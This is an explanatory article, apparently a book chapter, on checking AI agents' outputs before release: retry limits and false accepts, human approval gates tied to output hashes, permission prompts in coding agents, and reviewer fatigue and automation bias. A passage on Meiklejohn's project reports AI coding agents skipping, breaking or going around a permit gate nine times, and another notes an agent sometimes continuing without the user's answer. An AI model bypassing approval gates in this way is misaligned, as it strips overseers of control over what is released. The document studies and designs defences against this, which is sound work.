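The rate of false accepts rose with the number of tries, for the same reason as in the example: models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and wrong solutions were more likely to pass on the hard ones that remained. When a false accept did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models shown, even with no penalty for extra tries. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. The rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for some other models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Weaker models also produced more false accepts, and some could not match a single try by GPT-4o with any number of tries. The models are old, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any model whose check has false accepts.

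Iyengar later refined this result by showing how to choose the number of tries from a small pilot in which someone labels drafts as right or wrong. On new tasks, his method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tested, including one he adapted from a 2025 study by Singhi and others, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. But the company has to label the pilot, so it would need to know which of its past memos were good, and it can't run hidden tests for tasks like that.

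*NOVA* (2026) covers the extreme case where new valid outputs become rare. Even a small rate of false accepts can then make most of the accepted outputs invalid. If the system learns from accepted outputs, those errors also affect later ones. The carton agent would have this problem if it used last month's published memos as examples.

When many tasks share one budget, a check that accepts some wrong answers can increase the number of tasks solved. In *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a model worked on each problem until the check passed an answer. At some budgets, it solved more problems with a check that made false accepts, because these ended its work on hard problems sooner and left more tries for the others. This helps on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, but a company that also publishes the wrong ones has to deal with the consequences.

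### What feedback changes

The formula assumes that each try is independent of the last. An error message is meant to raise *g*, the chance that the next draft is good, so the tries are no longer independent. It can also raise *b*, because a bad draft that avoids the listed faults is more likely to pass.

Regenerating the memo can make it better or worse. If the agent is told that B's price should be €1.02, it can correct the price and reconsider its recommendation. If it is told that the reasons exceed 100 words, it has to cut something. It may cut the sentence about B's delivery charge, and the new draft would then meet the word limit but be worse than the old one. If it is told that a quotation doesn't appear in the supplier's letter, it can find the right passage or copy some other sentence from the letter.

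In the hard-task example, 67% of accepted drafts are bad. Suppose feedback doubles *g* from 0.05 to 0.1 (these numbers are invented too). If *b* stays at 0.1, the bad share falls to 49%. But if *b* rises to 0.3, the bad share rises to 74%, even though the agent writes twice as many good drafts. In general, feedback lowers the bad share only if it cuts the odds that a draft is bad by a larger factor than it raises the ratio of *b* to *a*.

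The best evidence that feedback corrects real errors comes from code. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran several programming tools with three models and allowed up to ten repairs per task. They scored one tool, a translator between programming languages, on a held-out test suite after every step. The first repair raised its completion rate by 32% on average, and no later repair added more than 2%. Repairs that only satisfied the tests the code had already failed would not have raised its score on held-out tests so much.

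Kiecker and colleagues also ran another tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, in two versions. The first repair multiplied the completion rate almost tenfold when the first prompt left out the tests, but added less than 5% when the prompt included them. Much of the gain from feedback in the first version came from information that the agent could have had from the start. The carton agent's first prompt should therefore include the contract. These completion rates don't establish whether the code was correct, because most of the tools counted a task as complete when it passed the automatic tests.

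The quality of feedback depends on the check that produces it. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) tested a system that turns written laboratory protocols into instructions for robots. One model writes the instructions and another checks them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker, regeneration clearly helped correct failed drafts. With another checker, it corrected practically none of the failed drafts written by smaller models.

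Requiring the model to reflect on its error in a fixed format may not help much either. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites work on "structure snowballing", in which a model fills in the reflection form correctly but gets no better at correcting itself. In a small pilot by Shapiro and colleagues, retries added calls but did not repair the weaker implementations.

### Retry limits, rejected drafts and the attempt count

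Most programs that retry have a limit of three or five, and Kiecker and colleagues note that developers rarely justify the number. In their tests, most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, and improvement was close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. *Prompt2Craft* (2025), which has a model plan how to assemble craft objects, allowed two further tries because more had made no significant improvement in early tests. Both results show when retrying stops helping, but they don't account for the harm from false accepts, which can justify a lower limit.

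The retry limit should also depend on the type of fault. A company can allow several retries for a missing field, since the check for it is close to exact. The check for a fault in the reasons is much less reliable, so one retry with feedback, followed by handing the output to a person, seems better. The limit should cover drafts started by any layer. If the pre-flight check allows three drafts per round, Airflow's reviewer sees five rounds, and the task has one retry, the agent could write 30 drafts for one memo.

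The company should keep rejected drafts where nobody can publish them. Someone has to read a sample of them to estimate *a*, because the published memos alone can't show how often the check refuses a good draft. Rejected drafts also show which clauses fail most often and whether one of them is out of date. Comparing the last two drafts shows whether the agent dropped the delivery charge to meet the word limit. The code in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* keeps a simple record of this kind, storing the raw output, the validation result and the type of error for every attempt.

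The reviewer should see how many attempts the agent made, because the number is evidence of how hard the task was. In the invented example, 10% of the outputs accepted on the first try are bad, compared with 35% on the second and 58% on the third, although all of them passed the same check.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in false accepts among mathematics answers sampled for training. Human experts reviewed answers that an automatic verifier had passed and judged 28% to be false accepts on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models that judged the same answers also found a rise but put the last figure at only 24% and 13%, so a company shouldn't rely on another model to estimate its own rate. The rates for business memos are probably different, but the reason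 for the rise applies to them too.

The number of attempts means less when the agent receives feedback, since the agent may have corrected two real errors before the third draft passed. It also means little if the first two drafts failed over a missing bracket. The reviewer therefore needs a list of the failed clauses next to the count. From a note such as "Third attempt; the first two recommended a supplier that delivers too late", the purchasing manager can see which part of the memo to read most carefully.

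## Tying a human approval to the exact output released

Suppose the purchasing manager reads the third draft of the carton memo, agrees with the choice of supplier A and clicks "Approve". Her approval protects the company only if the order that goes out is the one she approved, so a sign-off gate has to let only the approved output through.

Many approval steps don't guarantee that the output released is the one a person approved. The approval may come before the output exists, it may cover a file that someone can still change, or the agent may be able to skip it.

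### Where the gate can sit

A person can approve the agent's plan, each of its actions, or the finished output. She can also check a sample of outputs after release, but this isn't strictly a gate because it doesn't stop any output from being released.

| Placement | What the purchasing manager sees | What she can stop | What gets past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | How the agent will compare the offers | A bad method, such as ignoring delivery charges | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as a misread price |
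| Each action | One command, message or order at a time | A harmful step, such as an email to the wrong supplier | Errors that no single step reveals |
| Finished output | The memo and the order | Any error she can recognise from them | Harm the agent did while working |
| Sample afterwards | A few old memos | Repeats of an error she finds | Every error already released |

GitLab, which makes a software development platform, argues that the most important checkpoint should be on the plan. By the time an agent has written code, it has already settled the approach, scope and assumptions. A reviewer may then find mistakes in the code but "rarely reverses a bad plan". GitLab therefore wants a person to set the acceptance criteria and edge cases before the agent starts, so that the later reviewer only has to confirm that the agent carried out the plan.

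GitLab offers no figures, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports some that fit GitLab's argument. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its requests for permission to act. People may engage more with a plan than with a single command. However, most of the commands are probably routine, and some of the 39% may be minor revisions, since users can also reject a plan just to tell Claude what to change.

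GitLab's case is strongest for work that differs each time, like most programming tasks. The carton agent follows the same plan every Monday. Once the manager has approved a method that includes delivery charges, most of the remaining risk lies in how the agent carries it out, and she can't spot a wrong price by reading the plan. The company therefore needs a gate on the finished output too.

A Gartner article that ITmedia (2026) published in Japanese also describes a mid-task stop, where the agent asks for guidance because something is unclear. The article recommends approval before an action only if a wrong action would do more harm than the delay. It also warns that a gate on finished output works only if the company can reliably withhold the output. The company can withhold a memo in a staging folder, but not a chat reply that the customer reads as the agent writes it.

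The company also has to decide when to involve a person. Gartner suggests five triggers: low confidence, a sensitive subject, an attempt to exceed the agent's permissions, a large business impact, and random selection. GitLab recommends light checks for small, reversible changes, because teams learn to work around heavy checks that apply to every change.

### What a click leaves open

An approval can fail to control the release in three ways. Someone may change the text after the reviewer approves it, another release path may skip the approval step, or the agent may hold a credential that lets it publish without approval.

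Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, part of the documentation for its agent platform, shows how the first problem can arise. Its sample workflow waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense. The approval call passes on the workflow's identifier, the approver's name and the time, but no fingerprint of what was approved. This does little harm in the sample, since the workflow holds the expense while it waits. But if a developer used the same code for a memo in a shared folder, a colleague could edit the memo after it was approved, and the approval would still release it.

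The basic example may also mishandle timeouts. Cloudflare's separate timeout example treats an empty approval as a sign that time has run out, and stops. The basic example never checks for an empty approval, so it would process an expense that nobody approved if an expired wait returns nothing.

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate with several such holes. Meiklejohn was building a live-chat app with AI agents and wanted to slow them down. Each proposed code change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that the change worked. A program on the server checked the permit, but agents still skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times.

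One of his fixes was a hook, a script that runs on the developer's computer just before code goes to the server. The hook was optional, and each copy of the project needed its own installation. The agents had no reason to install it, because it didn't help with their task.

The hook also checked the files in the local working folder instead of the version the agent was about to send. If an agent corrects a permit in the folder but leaves the correction out of what it sends, the hook approves the corrected copy and the uncorrected one goes out. Some permits passed the local check for this reason and then failed on the server. The carton company would make the same mistake if it checked the memo in the agent's folder and then published whatever file the agent uploaded.

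Further patches created new faults. One version of the hook updated the evidence file on every attempt to send code, then blocked the attempt because a file had changed, so nobody could send anything.

Even once the gate worked as designed, it let through a change that broke the app. The change added an animation, and during a live concert it turned every page blank. It had a permit that pointed to evidence, and its tests had passed, but they had checked the page while it was still loading, before the crash. Meiklejohn had to bypass his own gate and roll back three releases directly at the hosting service, because going through the gate would have taken ten minutes, too long to wait.

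This is one developer's account of one project, and he admits he approved most of the failed fixes himself. Still, it shows why a company should plan an emergency route in advance. Such a route is another way past the gate, so using it should require a named person's approval and leave its own record.

### How a guarded commit works

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the guarded commit to close these gaps. To "commit" here means to take an action that nobody can simply undo, such as merging code or publishing an article. In their design, a program tests the approval immediately before the action. Four components do the work:

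- **The transaction manager** opens a transaction for each guarded action. It fixes the version of the approval policy and notes which ledger entries exist at that moment.
- **The plan validator** checks that every possible path to the action includes the right kind of approval.
- **The ledger** stores decisions and the evidence behind them. It is append-only, so programs can add entries but can't change or delete old ones.
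- **The adapter** carries out the action. No other component holds the credential for it.

The design treats these four components as trusted and the agent as untrusted. An attacker who takes over the agent can block an action but can't forge an approval or act without one. This guarantee fails if the attacker takes over any of the four components.

Each approval record in the ledger includes the time, details of the reviewer's authority, and a snapshot of the evidence she saw. It also identifies the version of the software that displayed the evidence, so someone can later reconstruct what was on her screen. The snapshot doesn't include anything she learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call to the supplier.

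Before it acts, the adapter tests four conditions:

1. **Path coverage.** The path that the workflow took must be one that the validated plan allows, and it must include the approval that this path requires. An approval from a different path doesn't count. The record of the path comes from the trusted software or from signed records of each step, never from the model.
2. **Pinned policy and ledger state.** The decision must rest on the same policy version and the same ledger entries that the transaction manager fixed at the start.
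3. **Identity of the artifact.** The artifact is whatever the adapter is about to release. Its hash, or digital fingerprint, must match the hash in the approval.
4. **Safe reuse or automation.** The workflow may reuse an earlier decision or apply an automatic rule in place of a new review, but only if it passes extra tests and adds a new entry to the ledger.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action, so the design fails closed.

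All of this depends on credential confinement, or keeping the credential where the agent can't reach it. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe three methods, which a company can combine. The transaction manager can issue a short-lived token that works only for one transaction and one artifact, and give it only to the adapter. The network can block every connection from the agent to the outside system except those through the adapter. Or the company can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can request the action but can't see the credential.

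### The carton order as a guarded commit

The company should put the memo and the order form in one package and compute the hash from both, because submitting the order is the action that needs guarding. If the hash covered only the memo, the manager could approve a memo that recommends A while the agent submitted an order form for C.

A normal week would go like this:

1. On Monday, the transaction manager opens a transaction and fixes the policy version and the state of the ledger.
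2. The validator confirms that the plan has the manager's approval between the pre-flight check and the order.
3. The agent reads the offers and drafts the package, which passes the pre-flight check.
4. The manager sees the package, the suppliers' forms and letters, and the results of the checks. She approves, and the ledger stores her decision with the hash of the package.
5. The adapter tests the four conditions and places the order with A, using a credential that the agent has never had.

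Suppose the company also has a path for rush orders, which the operations director must approve. If the agent sends an ordinary order down the rush path, the adapter blocks it because the purchasing manager's approval doesn't count there.

The manager can also edit the package during her review, for example by raising the quantity from 2,000 to 2,100 cartons. The program applies her change to the draft and stores hashes of the draft she read, her change and the result. The adapter will release only the result. None of the four conditions requires a new pre-flight check after an edit, so the order could go out with the wrong total if she forgets to update it. The company can prevent this by changing the plan to require that check after each edit.

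Suppose the agent changes the quantity to 20,000 on Tuesday evening, after the manager has approved the order. The package now has a new hash, and the ledger has no approval for it, so the adapter won't place the order. The same would happen if someone had only removed a comma, because even a harmless edit changes the hash. Either way, the manager has to approve the new version.

The hash doesn't help when the package stays the same and the facts change. If A raises its price on Tuesday afternoon, all four conditions still hold and the adapter orders at the old price. The company could have the program compare the order with A's current form just before release, or let approvals expire after a few hours.

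Fixing the policy at the start of a transaction has a similar drawback. If the company decides at noon on Monday that the finance director must approve all carton orders, an order that began that morning can still go out on the purchasing manager's approval. Fixing the policy makes past decisions easier to audit, because each belongs to a single version of the rules, but the company would have to cancel open transactions to apply an urgent change to them.

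If the supplier's system fails to respond, the adapter tries again with a key computed from the approval record. The system can use the key to recognise a repeated request and avoid delivering twice as many cartons. This works only if the system supports such keys.

The design allows the workflow to reuse the manager's earlier decision instead of asking her every week, if the policy is the same, the circumstances match, and her authority is still valid. The carton offers barely change from week to week, but their dates always do, so an exact comparison would never find a match. If the company left the dates out of the comparison, last week's approval of A would also cover a week in which A delivers too late. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn about such overly broad matches and consider reuse safe only when the comparison includes everything that matters to the decision, or a separate check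 covers what it omits.

### Tests on synthetic plans and past decisions

To test the plan validator, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 workflow plans, including some in which the approval was missing, was of the wrong type, or covered only some of the paths. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. It was designed to find these faults, so the result shows that the code works but not that a real agent couldn't bypass the approval gate.

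The plans also contained no loops. A company that regenerates failed drafts has to write the loop out as a fixed number of steps before the validator can check it, which is another reason to set a retry limit.

The researchers then converted 271,035 public records of human decisions about code changes, Wikipedia translations and writing suggestions into their ledger's format. In all 252,386 cases where a record included the artifact, the program reproduced its hash, which shows that the ledger can store such material without altering it. None of the records contained proof of the reviewer's authority, so the researchers could test the authority check only with invented credentials.

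They also asked how many reviews the system could skip, and how often its decision would then differ from the one a person had made:

| Records | Number | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Different decision among those skipped by reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
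| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | about 38% |

The rule for code changes skipped the review if a change affected only documentation, and its decisions rarely differed from the reviewers'. The rule for translations skipped the review if a passage was short, came from a low-risk subject and passed checks on vocabulary and structure. It did badly. It let the system skip another 8.2% of all reviews, but people had made a different decision in roughly 63% of those cases, or 5.2% of all cases.

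The ledger stores the reason for every decision, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this one rule. They also searched all 25,004 disagreements in the skipped translation reviews for typical patterns. In 3,444, people had smoothed clumsy wording, moved phrases or replaced terms, none of which the rule's checks could detect. The researchers left the rest unclassified and did not check the labels by hand. A disagreement doesn't prove the system was wrong, since an editor may change an acceptable sentence.

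Reuse without any rule did poorly on translations too, with a different decision in about a third of the skipped cases. This may be partly because the researchers counted two translations as a match if they had the same source passage, languages and policy version, even if the draft translations differed. An approval of a good draft could therefore carry over to a bad draft of the same passage. The comparison for writing suggestions likewise used the preceding text and the prompt, but not the suggestion itself.

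These tests show that the design is feasible. The researchers did not compare it with an approval system already in use, such as GitHub's protected branches, which can block a code change until someone approves it. They looked at existing coding agents, policy checkers and workflow engines and found none that checks all four conditions without extra work, though a company could configure some of them to come closer. They concede that the design adds little to a system that already stores equivalent evidence and approvals. A valid record shows that an authorised person approved the output, but not that the person judged it well.

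### How many workflows have a gate

Approval steps of any kind seem rare. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a tool that lets people connect language models to services such as email and databases with little programming. They traced each model's output through the workflow to see whether it could reach an outside service and which steps came in between.

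| What stands between the model and an outside service | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval on at least one path | 167 | 2.8% |
| Program logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Nothing that the researchers detected | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No path to an outside service found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No model step the researchers could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

Of the 4,268 workflows in which the output can reach an outside service, 3.9% include a person's approval. The share with a complete gate may be lower, because Tang and colleagues counted a workflow as human-gated if any path had an approval. A workflow that requires approval to post to Slack but not to send emails would count, even though it fails the path-coverage condition of a guarded commit.

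The study may also miss some human control. It counted an approval step only when there were clear signs of one, such as the words "wait for approval". One of its examples has no approval step but saves the model's replies as Gmail drafts for a person to send. Public workflows are often demonstrations, and companies may add approvals to their private versions. The figures describe how people design these workflows and don't measure what happens when the workflows run.

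One of the 167 handles a missing answer well. It sends the model's text to a reviewer by Slack or email and has separate branches for approval, rejection and timeout. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the workflow alerts a manager and publishes nothing.

### Permission prompts in coding and browsing agents

Coding agents usually gate individual actions with a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode can read files freely but stops before most edits, commands and network connections. In plan mode, it normally can't edit anything until the user approves a plan. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, but most read-only actions and file edits in the project folder skip this review.

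Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Manual mode is still the default for Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic justifies the change partly by noting that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many click without reading. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

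When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", which accepts the plan and also hands the review of later actions to the classifier. A user who wants to see each edit has to choose the second option. The first option is close to GitLab's recommendation that a person focus on the plan, with lighter checks afterwards, but a user may not realise that she has agreed to the lighter checks as well as the plan.

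In auto mode, the classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, so if she writes "wait until I review before deploying", it blocks deployments until she lifts the restriction. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose this instruction when it shortens a long conversation. A deny rule in the settings doesn't depend on the conversation and applies in every mode. By default, the classifier blocks merging a code change that no person has approved, but it lets Claude Code push changes directly to the project's main branch. A team that wants to review those changes first has to add a rule or protect the branch on the server.

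OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex, its coding agent. A sandbox limits what Codex can do, and an approval policy determines when it has to ask for approval. By default on a user's computer, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it needs permission to change files elsewhere or use the network. If the user turns off the approval prompts, the sandbox still applies unless she turns that off too.

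Users can also send these requests to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI argues that the agent doing the work shouldn't judge them, because developers optimised it to finish tasks and it may treat an approval as an obstacle. If the reviewing agent fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

Codex's cloud version has a form of credential confinement. It makes stored secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't use them to publish anything. This doesn't cover credentials that someone has left in the project's files.

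Browsing agents have used similar prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations before high-impact actions and a "watch mode" in which the user had to supervise the agent on certain websites. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists paying for the items in a shopping cart as an action that needed the user's approval. It also reports that the agent could sometimes continue when a user didn't answer a request for feedback. Spur, a company that sells customer-service software, reports that OpenAI has since replaced this agent with ChatGPT Work, which launched in July 2026. In Anthropic's browser extension, auto mode blocks actions that could send page content or login details to another site.

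These prompts limit what an agent can do while it works, but they rarely show the user the finished product. If a coding agent handled the carton order, the manager might see a request to run a script called "place_order", but not which memo or quantity the script would use. Codex can export a record of each approval to a company's monitoring system, but this is off by default and can't stop the wrong order from going out.

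## How well reviewers catch bad outputs

The purchasing manager can overlook supplier B's delivery charge even when her approval is genuine, recorded and tied to the right order. Two rates describe how well she reviews. Her catch rate is the share of bad outputs she refuses, and her false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs she refuses by mistake. Both are needed to judge her reviewing, because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything or avoid false alarms by approving everything.

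### Eight bad outputs and 49 wrong refusals

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs that have passed their pre-flight check, and 20 of them are bad. She catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but they give a typical pattern:

| | Refused | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
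| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The reviewer cuts the share of published outputs that are bad from 2% to 0.9%, but 49 of her 61 refusals are of good outputs. Because 98% of the outputs she reviews are good, even a low false-alarm rate produces more wrong refusals than right ones, so these mistakes don't mean she is careless.

Her employer mostly notices her wrong refusals. Each one annoys a colleague straight away, because the colleague has to wait while the agent writes another draft and she reads it. The eight bad outputs she missed come to light weeks later or never, and nobody notices the 12 she caught because they did no harm. A manager who looks at the complaints could reasonably ask her to refuse an output only when she is sure.

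Suppose she agrees, and her false-alarm rate drops to 1% while her catch rate drops to 30%. She now refuses about 16 outputs, 10 of them wrongly, and her approval rate rises from 94% to 98%. Everyone is happier with her, but 14 bad outputs get published instead of eight. The company has avoided 39 wrong refusals but published six more bad outputs, which is an improvement only if a bad output does less harm than about six and a half wrong refusals. That may be true of an internal summary, but it is unlikely to be true of an order for cartons that arrive after the deadline.

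The time needed for corrections adds to the pressure. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians on a portal that drafts the physicians' replies. Doctors who overlook a mistake in a draft can move on to the next patient sooner than those who find it and have to fix it.

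When the agent produces fewer bad outputs, a larger share of the reviewer's refusals are mistakes, even if she is just as accurate. If only five of the 1,000 outputs are bad, and she still catches the same share of bad outputs and wrongly refuses the same share of good ones, she catches three, and about 94% of her refusals are mistakes. But her rates probably won't stay the same, because people find rare faults harder to spot.

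### Why rare faults slip through

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that a picture had none, which suggests they gave up the search sooner. Psychologists call the increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

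Experts have the same difficulty. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' normal work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where half the cases were positive. Cancer is much rarer in normal work. Screening in North America typically finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

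A reviewer's catch rate also varies by type of fault. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A purchasing manager who sees misread prices every month may be good at catching them but very bad at catching an instruction that a supplier has planted in a letter, which she might see once in her career.

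There are at least two explanations for these misses. People may search less of the picture when they don't expect to find anything, or they may stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour the second explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

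Removing faults before the reviewer sees them is still a good idea, even though people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, people searching 1,000 pictures would miss 35 tools if 500 were present and three if 10 were present. But a company can't assume that a reviewer who caught 60% of the bad drafts before it introduced a pre-flight check will still catch 60% of those that remain, because they are fewer and are the ones the check couldn't find. It is uncertain how much of the effect carries over from pictures to memos, since reading a page of reasons takes longer than glancing at an X-ray and involves more than finding an object.

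### Deference to automated advice

Reviewing a memo also differs from looking for a tool in a picture because the memo comes with an answer. It recommends a supplier and gives reasons, and people tend to accept what an automated system recommends, a tendency called automation bias.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on automation bias and on the related problem of complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when the manager orders from B because the memo recommends B. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The manager would make that error if she didn't look for missing charges because the pre-flight check had passed.

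Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both beginners and experts. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions don't prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of both problems to attention, so telling the manager to be careful would probably achieve little if she is also answering the phone.

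Most of those experiments predate language models, but a randomised trial from 2025 tested doctors with ChatGPT. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports the results. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

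Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups got sound advice in three of them. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the loss in those was about 28 points, roughly twice the average. Some of the difference may come from missing help rather than from doctors being misled, because a doctor who recognised and ignored bad advice would still have lacked the good advice the other group got. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the two effects.

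Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in a working system. Half the recommendations in the second group were wrong, so doctors had many chances to become suspicious. A reviewer who sees one bad output in 50 has much less reason to doubt the next one.

### When approval becomes routine

People who approve one request after another may stop reading them. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

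This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents, and the number is very low. It may be higher in real work, because the testers had no codebase of their own to protect, or lower, because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The fall from 17% to 5% might partly reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Testers also learn from each harmless prompt that danger is unlikely, so it is hard to separate the effect of routine from the effect of expecting danger to be rare.

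Fatigue doesn't explain even the 17%, so shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers good reviewers. Perhaps they assumed that someone else had made the environment safe, or didn't understand the commands.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules allow practically any command, either explicitly or by allowing a programming language that can run one.

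People often read a number like Claude Code's 97% approval rate as proof of carelessness, but it can't show that by itself. If *p* is the share of bad outputs, *c* the catch rate and *q* the false-alarm rate, then

```
refusal rate = pc + (1 − p)q
```

A refusal rate of 3% fits very different reviewers. All of these are invented:

| Bad outputs | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Refusal rate | Bad outputs published per 1,000 |
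|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 2.7% | 3% | 2 |
| 3% | 0% | 3.1% | 3% | 30 |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 3% | 70 |

The first reviewer is perfect and the third does no better than chance, but their employer would see the same approval rate for both.

An approval rate limits the catch rate, because a reviewer can't catch more bad outputs than she refuses. To calculate that limit, the company needs an estimate of how many outputs are bad. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes an early test in which doctors judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients could put the patient at risk if sent unedited. A reviewer who approved 97% of such drafts without changes could catch at most 42% of the risky ones, even if every draft she refused was risky.

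Nobody has published the share of Claude Code's prompts that a user ought to refuse. If nearly all are harmless, the 97% could reflect good judgement. The test with planted commands is much stronger evidence that people don't read the prompts, because the right answer was known.

Low use of an agent's drafts is just as ambiguous. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies drafted for them. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many drafts may have gone unused because no reply was needed rather than because reviewers found fault with them. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that draft quality made some difference.

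### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte. The government had paid 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, which reviewed a computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The Associated Press (2025) described the report's apparent errors in *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

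Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report and found up to 20 errors. One footnote credited a law professor at his university with a book that didn't exist. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Rudge alerted the media. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the model had produced the errors, though language models are known to invent references.

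A large professional firm and a government department had both handled the report before anyone outside read it, and both had the expertise to find the errors. But a fabricated reference looks exactly like a real one, and a reader of a 237-page report has little reason to stop at any particular footnote. Rudge stopped at one because he knew the person it named.

Looking for these errors was also a poor use of a reviewer's attention, because a librarian or a program could have looked up each title and searched the judgment for the quotation without knowing any welfare law. The carton memo's contract similarly requires every quotation to appear word for word in the supplier's letter. If Deloitte had applied such a rule to every reference, its reviewers could have concentrated on the argument.

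The department maintained that the substance of the report was sound, and the recommendations did not change. That may be right, but a reader of the first version couldn't have known it. When a reference cited for a claim turns out not to exist, someone has to check whether anything else supports the claim.

### What a good reviewer adds

Reviewers are still useful. In the invented example, the reviewer who catches 60% of bad outputs stops 12 that had passed every automatic check, and real reviewers sometimes do better. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, cites a study of clinical notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

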